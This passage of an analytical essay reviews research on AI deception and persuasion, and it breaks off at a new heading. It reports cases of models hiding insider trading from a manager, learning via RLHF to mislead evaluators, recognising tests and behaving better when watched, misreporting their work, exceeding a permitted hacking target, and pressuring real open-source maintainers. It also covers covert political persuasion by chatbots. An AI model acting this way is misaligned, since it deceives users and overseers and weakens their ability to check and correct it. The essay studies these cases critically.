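Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm in financial trouble. It received an inside tip about a merger, and its manager had made clear that trading on such tips was not allowed. GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway and then gave the manager a different reason for the trade, even though its private notes mentioned the tip. Nobody had told it to hide anything, but the researchers had designed the situation to put it under heavy pressure.

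GPT-4 also misled someone outside a simulation. Ren and colleagues recall that in testing before its release, it pretended to be visually impaired to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

### Rewarding approval

Post-training that rewards approval can teach a model to deceive without anyone intending it, because the most convincing reply isn't always true. Suppose a correct explanation in response to a hard question convinces 70 percent of raters, a wrong answer backed by a made-up quotation convinces 75 percent, and a wrong answer with no support convinces 30 percent. Training on the raters' approval will favour the answer with the made-up quotation.

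Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They trained small models to answer questions about a long text and argue for their answers, and to write short programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for judging correctly.

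For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings on this same task and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest checks, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple checks.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
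|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest checks | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly any more correct. With the reward model based on task ratings, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers after training, up from 42.9 percent before and more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

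The evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The last two columns also cover only questions and problems that both versions got wrong, so the trained model didn't have an easier set. Training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the model would invent irrelevant evidence or argue for one answer and finish on the other. Afterwards, it invented evidence that fitted its answer and argued consistently. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every check an evaluator wrote.

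When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong. The problem was therefore what the training rewarded rather than training in general.

The time limits forced evaluators to rely on the model's argument, because nobody can read passages of several thousand words in three minutes. With an hour per question, they would have caught more errors. The models were also very small by today's standards. But people who use chatbots rarely spend an hour checking a reply, and users who rate replies in passing probably spend less than three minutes.

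Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. It fits Park and colleagues' account, since the model regularly caused false beliefs in pursuit of a reward. It might not be lying in the MASK sense, because nobody checked whether the model would have given the right answer when there was nothing to gain, and it may have been wrong as well as convincing.

### Learning whom to mislead

Developers can also train models on the thumbs up or down that users give, which is free to collect. Unlike anonymous paid raters, users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to treat different users differently.

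Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on user feedback with a small Llama model. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the Llama model on the ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

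Not everyone would realistically reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when that share was 2 percent, the model learned to recognise those users from the description of their character. It encouraged them and advised everyone else sensibly, because treating the groups differently earned the most approval from both.

Behaviour like this is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are affected, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none that involve an affected user (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also found few problems in the trained models.

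The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The background text for the susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result held without that hint. It remains unknown how many real users would reward bad advice and how clearly a model could identify them.

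### Flattery

Flattery is the mildest and most common form of the same problem. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that found models tend to confirm what users already believe, and that gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model praised almost anything users said. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Williams and colleagues had simulated a similar process a few months earlier, but OpenAI's case involved real users and had a far milder outcome.

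Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured flattery across 11 models. The models endorsed what people said they had done about 50 percent more often than human respondents did, even when it involved deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Companies that train on ratings or want repeat visits therefore have a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

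A model that agrees with a user isn't deceiving them if it would give everyone the same answer. Testers can check this with the same logic as MASK, by describing a quarrel from the other person's side and seeing whether the model takes that side instead.

### Training against covert behaviour

Training can also reduce deception. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an attempt to train it out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers taught the models to read and reason about a short set of rules against covert action before doing anything. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training.

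| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Nobody instructed the models to act covertly, but the researchers chose situations where doing so would help with some goal, and in some cases they supplied the goal. The 13 percent is therefore a rate for stress tests. The last row covers conversations closer to ordinary use, in which, for example, the model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI measured these differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the others, but a reduction by about half is much smaller than a thirtyfold one. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand the difference.

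One possible reason is that the models recognised that the tests were artificial. In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), for example, researchers asked o3 whether a transcript showed it deliberately doing badly on a test, and told it that answering yes would stop its release. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had correctly worked out that the question was a test. In rare cases it answered falsely.

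After the training, the share of cases in which o3 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. Recognising a test makes o3 behave better, since it took fewer covert actions when the researchers added such remarks to its reasoning and more when they removed them.

It is less clear how much of the improvement this explains. Covert actions by o3 fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if all of the 4.5 percent would otherwise have been covert actions, about 8 points of the drop would still be unexplained. This is reassuring only if models say so in writing whenever they recognise a test, which is not guaranteed.

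During a separate OpenAI training run that was meant only to improve ability and included no honesty training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested also rose, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent.

### The models of 2026

When companies release a model, they publish a "system card", a report on its abilities and risks. Judging by the scores in these cards, models have become much more honest since 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's cards, gives a MASK honesty rate of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and about 90 percent for two slightly older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 73 percent, if Anthropic scored the test as Ren and colleagues did. However, a thousand of the test's examples have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

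Another of Anthropic's tests measured how honestly models summarise code. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Sonnet 4.6 scored 89 percent on MASK, so a model can do well on one test of honesty and badly on another. The code-summary test matters more for people who rely on an agent to report on its own work.

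Progress has also been uneven. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models and complied more often when a company's instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false. In the same card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no long-running strategic deception.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals as "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the same rating for the newer Mythos 5.2. But a model could misreport its work every day without coming close to causing a catastrophe, so the rating is little evidence about everyday deception.

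Models' ability to recognize tests is a much bigger problem for such results now than it was for o3. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the system card for Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how the choices changed. If the model was more careful in those transcripts, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

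peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly. (Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards.) In a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7 percent. The line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well, and peralice calls this a tentative result from a couple of days' work. On other tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed not to cheat at all. A closer look found that it had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made them appear to follow the rules.

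A model can behave badly even when it recognises that it is in a simulation. In the test described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 ran a simulated business. It lied and colluded on prices, and noted in its reasoning that the customers were simulated. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. The testers speculate that it avoided the acts that are easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones. They warn against reading too much into one test, and it is unclear how much lying to simulated customers reveals about how a model would treat real ones.

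The results for OpenAI's models raise the same difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. This measures whether the model stays within bounds, which isn't the same as honesty. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research concluded its own tests of Astra were of limited use as a result. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on a web forum, argues that a model only pretending to share its developer's aims could pass many of the published tests.

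Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Messages to real people

A computer security test in July 2026 led to deception aimed at people who had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge for AI agents on a simulated network, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action towards real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

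The most serious case involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. An agent submitted a malicious change, then invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One suspicious recipient opened the code in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

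The agent had made up the people whose names it used in its messages, so it can't have been misled by wrong information. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that it kept looking for ways to complete the task, and some of the ways it found involved people.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse of the models' hacking skills, to see the most they could do. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the task. The error can't be the full explanation, since agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

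AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was fictional. An agent that believed it was in a simulation would be more like Cicero playing its board game than like a fraudster, though the maintainer would have received the same messages.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned action. That share isn't a good measure of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026), OpenAI adds that the conditions don't reflect ordinary use. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked,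 so it discovered this case only afterwards, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system.

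## Field experiments and records of real campaigns

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pick a subject and pay people to discuss it. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it unasked and risk annoying the user. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot still persuades people under those conditions.

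The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a daily news digest, so that people could use it in place of their usual one. Participants could switch between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot and earned small payments for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

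The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's own position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- In the control group (1,106 people), it had no such instruction.
- In the third group (632 people), it had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's position.

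The hidden instruction was mild, allowing the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Someone who asked whether AI would replace accountants might get a normal answer that also mentioned basic income as one way to soften the effect of job losses.

The table gives the effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. In the last row, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote.

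| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

Velez and colleagues call the stealth effect statistically significant, but it only just passes the one-sided test they had registered, which looks for movement only in the intended direction. A two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

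### Why the stealth effect was so small

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers raised exposure by adding an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page.

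This explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the whole effect came from those conversations, the effect on the people they reached was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is also a much weaker treatment than an open conversation. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

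Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while a stealth participant might have seen the last remark weeks earlier. In the British opinion experiments, roughly 40 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure this with another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.10, though these people may differ from the others in more than timing.

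The researchers also used participants' earlier conversations to estimate how many openings each would probably give the chatbot. The top third had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.8, yet the top third didn't change their views more. The study was too small for this to show that repetition doesn't help. If an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations produced the effect of 0.034, one more would add about 0.03, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size between the two groups.

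An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. In the third week, the researchers asked everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot. Under hidden instructions, it argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. A chatbot can therefore covertly move opinion several times as far as it did on basic income, provided people are already discussing the subject.

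### One topic and many users

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Their study is the best available evidence on what happens when a company quietly adds a political instruction to a general-purpose chatbot, and it is fairly reassuring. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up easily, so it would probably be harder to influence users' views on abortion or a presidential election. About 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform were about abortion.

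The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of influence. Someone who asks a shopping assistant which laptop to buy has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for it to come up. The same is true when an analyst asks a coding agent which method to use, or a voter asks how to vote. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. If Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations in a week, the same share would be 10,000 requests.

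A small effect can also add up across many users, but the interval for the 1 percent estimate for stealth persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the total could still be zero. If stealth persuasion did move 1 percent of a chatbot's 10 million users, that would be 100,000 people, at almost no cost to the company. Moving as many people openly would take about 480,000 conversations, even at the full immediate effect. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

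A company would also have to worry about its users noticing. People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used and trusted it about as much as the control group did. Since the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, the experiment can't show whether people would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

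The study's chatbot may have been less persuasive than a determined company's would be, because its instruction was deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully could get a larger effect but would be easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

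### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided having to start an argument by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue with them. OpenAI used the same forum for its persuasion tests. The experiment ran for several months, ending in early 2025, and nobody on the forum knew about it. PC Gamer's *Outraged redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments, which were three to six times more persuasive than human ones.

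Forum members mark a comment that has changed their view with a "delta", so the researchers could see whether the people they were trying to persuade said they had been persuaded. That made the experiment better evidence than OpenAI's tests with outside raters, and the setting was real. But a delta is easy to give and may mean only that the argument was interesting. The human comments also weren't a proper control group, because the researchers could choose which posts their accounts answered and when, while the human comments came from whoever replied. The factor of three to six therefore may not be due to the writing alone.

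The accounts also lied about who they were. The moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, lists an AI posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, the AI claimed to have had a sexual relationship at 15 with a 22-year-old woman. Readers give weight to such stories because they think somebody lived through them. This is deception by any of the definitions discussed earlier, and it means that the result reflects both the quality of the arguments and the persuasive effect of invented testimony.

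A second model had guessed the posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the models that wrote the comments used these guesses. The moderators said that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to these personalised arguments without consulting it.

The researchers defended themselves in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. In their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they point to warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

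Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She objected that the researchers had manipulated people through deception and without their consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said it had also harmed the forum itself, because members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people. This loss of trust affects every member, including those who never saw one of the comments, so checking each comment wouldn't have prevented it.

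The moderators also argued that the study showed nothing new, because OpenAI had done similar research with a downloaded copy of the forum. This goes too far, since a downloaded copy can't reveal whether a comment would have changed the original poster's mind. Still, the forum experiment seems unnecessary. Participants in the stealth experiment had agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material, and the researchers could still keep the topic secret. This consent may have made people a little more guarded, but that is a small drawback.

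The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first said that the risks were minimal and that it had no power to stop publication. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*), so other researchers probably won't be able to check the figure of three to six.

### Attachment and goodbyes

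Neither experiment measured what happens when people grow fond of a chatbot. AISI ran a four-week trial in which about 2,000 adults talked to chatbots that behaved more like a friend or more like a tool. In AISI's long-running studies, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern Gausen describes as addiction-like. People became most attached to a chatbot that acted moderately, rather than extremely, eager for a relationship.

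If enjoyment falls while attachment grows, a company that trains its model on how much people like each reply would see the decline, but one that trains on how often they come back would see only success. The result for moderate friendliness also means that comparing only a cold chatbot with a very friendly one could miss the version with the largest effect.

"Addiction-like" is a strong term for a four-week study. Someone who enjoys a new café less on the tenth visit but still plans to return has a habit, and most habits are harmless. The finding would be more worrying if it led people to neglect friends or work, or if attachment made them easier to persuade. In the stealth experiment, which is slightly relevant to that last possibility, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.06 standard deviations and the others by 0.02, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

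Some products already exploit users' attachment. De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and found that they use guilt to keep people talking after they say goodbye. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini also counted appeals to guilt, but in those tests a researcher had given the model its goal. People use companion apps at home, and the tactic serves an obvious commercial purpose. Getting one more reply from someone who is already in the conversation is also much easier than changing their opinion.

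### What a persuaded voter costs

Political campaigns have to pay to find an audience before they can persuade it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind with a chatbot and with an advertisement. In their survey experiments, the two were about equally persuasive. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect fell to about 5 points five weeks later.

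For advertisements, the calculation has three steps.

1. Showing a video that viewers can't skip costs $50 per thousand views at election time, or 5 cents a view.
2. People pay less attention at home than in a survey, so the researchers assume that only 1 percent of the 5-point effect survives. That is 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views.
3. Two thousand views at 5 cents each cost $100.

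For chatbots, they bought $199.74 of advertising on Meta that invited people to talk to one, and got 55 conversations. With computing costs, each conversation came to $3.68. If one conversation in twenty changes a mind, the cost is $74 per voter. Offering people $1 to take part reduced it to $53, and recruiting them from Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, to $48. The published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

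The comparison depends almost entirely on the second step. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's survey effect would persist in the real world. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because field studies usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For chatbots, they assumed that 100 percent of the effect would persist. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

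| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per voter | Chatbot, per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as published) | $100 | $48–$75 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–$75 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–$540 |

By the median expert's figure, advertisements are about seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots, even if chatbots are as persuasive outside the survey as in it. They are probably less persuasive outside it, since Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did. But the study used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have had larger effects on the same immigration question, about 20 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbots' cost per voter would fall by about a third.

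Simon cites the range of $48 to $75 as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. The estimate is too uncertain to show that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements. A conversation on Meta cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents paid for the model and the rest for getting someone to talk to it, so even a free model would hardly change the total.

Chatbots are also hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, an advertisement that offered payment reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least twice, fewer than one for every 100 people reached.

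### Texting 100,000 voters

In the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns used AI models to converse with voters by text message. A person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who considers himself "pretty against AI" but used chatbots to make voters feel heard. Chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and campaigns use them both to persuade voters and to record what they care about.

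Most people do not reply to political text messages that use AI. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9 percent. The firm Vector Political gave a much higher reply rate in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, saying that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts.

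Vector Political sells the service, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but its totals are consistent with its percentages. It had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1,000 per 100,000 texts. Its stated rates imply 500 to 2,000 longer exchanges per 100,000 texts.

Suppose a campaign spends $3,000 to text 100,000 people at an invented price of 3 cents each. At the rates Tadepalli gives, 1,700 people reply and 170 to 340 stay engaged. Suppose also that each of these conversations raises the chance of voting for the candidate by 5 percentage points, as the model arguing for Mark Carney did in the Canadian experiment. The campaign then gains between 8.5 (170 × 0.05) and 17 (340 × 0.05) votes.

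| Figures from | Replies | Longer conversations | Votes gained | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign, cited by Tadepalli | 1,700 | 170–340 | 9–17 | $180–$350 |
| Vector Political, cited by NPR | 5,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 | 25–100 | $30–$120 |

The number of people who have a conversation matters more here than the effect of each conversation. Even if each one moved people by 21 points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the first campaign would gain at most about 71 votes. People who answer a campaign's texts may also be unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to be harder to persuade than the average participant in an experiment.

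Text message reminders raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 250 extra voters per 100,000 people, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. If 60 percent of those voters chose the campaign that sent the texts, it would gain 150 votes and its opponent 100, so its lead would grow by 50. Seventeen people who switched from the opponent would increase the lead by 34, because each also takes a vote from the other side. A chatbot that argues very well may therefore help a campaign about as much as a plain reminder to vote, or less.

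### Advertisements, polls and influence operations

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements than on chatbots. Tadepalli puts the total for the 2026 midterms at $187 million or more, about 90 percent of it from Republicans, who lost badly. He argues that if AI had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

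This is only evidence against a very large effect. If the advertisements had worked before the last polls, those polls would already have included the effect. If the polls overestimated Republicans by four and a half points and the advertisements then gained them half a point in the last week, the result would have been the same four-point miss. AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of AI persuasion. In the experiments, much of the models' advantage came from conversation and from how much they could write, and viewers can't converse with an advertisement, even if a model made the pictures.

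The 2024 election had been similar. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the expected surge of AI misinformation didn't happen. People misled voters with ordinary posts and pictures taken out of context, because those worked well enough. This suggests that false content was already easy to produce, so making it even easier changed little.

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including ones run from Russia, China and Iran. The first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

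Like the text messages, these operations failed because they didn't find an audience. But OpenAI can report only on operations that used its models and that it caught. An operation that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. The Breakout Scale measures how widely an operation spreads, so one that won over a few hundred people in private messages would score low even if every conversation succeeded.

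### Why seeing no effect proves little

Tadepalli concludes from these records that AI's success at persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. How strongly the records support this depends on how large an effect one expected.

Suppose you thought before the midterms that AI persuasion was equally likely to move the national result by ten points or not at all. A ten-point shift would be hard to miss, so say the chance of seeing no trace was 5 percent if the shift happened and 95 percent if AI had no effect. Seeing no trace then lowers the probability of the ten-point effect from 50 percent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5 percent, so the records do count against AI that can sway whole electorates.

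Now suppose the alternative was an effect of half a point, which would still decide some close races. Polls often miss by more than that for other reasons, so the effect might leave no visible trace 90 percent of the time. Seeing no trace would then lower its probability only from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 49 percent.

The public records are also incomplete. Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about it, partly because they don't know how voters would react. A campaign that had found a very effective method would have even more reason to keep quiet.

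Even a good field experiment could miss an effect as small as the one in the texting example. Ballots are secret, but even if a campaign could see them, text a random half of its list and compare how the two halves voted, it would need a list of about 270 million people, roughly every adult in the United States, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting 17 extra votes per 100,000 people.

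## Whether these abilities could be turned against deployers

The people persuaded in these studies were mostly voters, shoppers and paid participants. But the companies and institutions that deploy models also read what the models write, and rely on it for code, contracts and policies. A model could therefore influence its deployer, perhaps in a direction the deployer wouldn't have chosen. This worry rests on four premises.

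1. The model can influence the people who supervise it.
2. It has some aim or bias that differs from theirs.
3. It has the opportunity, because it advises them or works for them on things that matter.
4. They wouldn't notice in time.

All four conditions have to hold, but they aren't independent, because a persuasive model could also talk people into giving it more access or out of their suspicions.

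The second premise could be true in three ways. A model may have an unintended bias that spreads through its advice. An insider or attacker may have given it a hidden aim. Or it may have developed an aim of its own in training.

### Influence and opportunity at work

There is strong evidence that models can influence people in general, but much less evidence that they can influence their supervisors. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that beat champion debaters were talking to strangers. An engineer who reviews an agent's code has seen its mistakes before, can run the code, and can ask a colleague. But she has also told the agent a lot about what she wants, and she doesn't have time to check everything.

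The closest evidence is the study in which 50 analysts followed a coding agent's randomly assigned preference 86 percent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that models' preferences could determine decisions in science and policy in this way, including in AI safety research. But the analysts were choosing between defensible methods, so the study doesn't show whether they would have followed the agent on a question such as whether to restrict or replace it.

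Opportunity is easier to establish. The chatbot in the stealth experiment had to wait for its subject to come up, but people bring a workplace agent the decisions it might influence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that AI companies already rely on models to supervise other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses how dangerous the company's models are and includes Claude's own review of that assessment. Claude may well spot errors that people missed, but if it did have a hidden aim, its review could not be relied on.

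Deployers have more control over opportunity than over the other premises, because they decide which systems a model can access and which decisions it advises on. Restricting either means losing the work the model would have done there.

### A bias nobody intended

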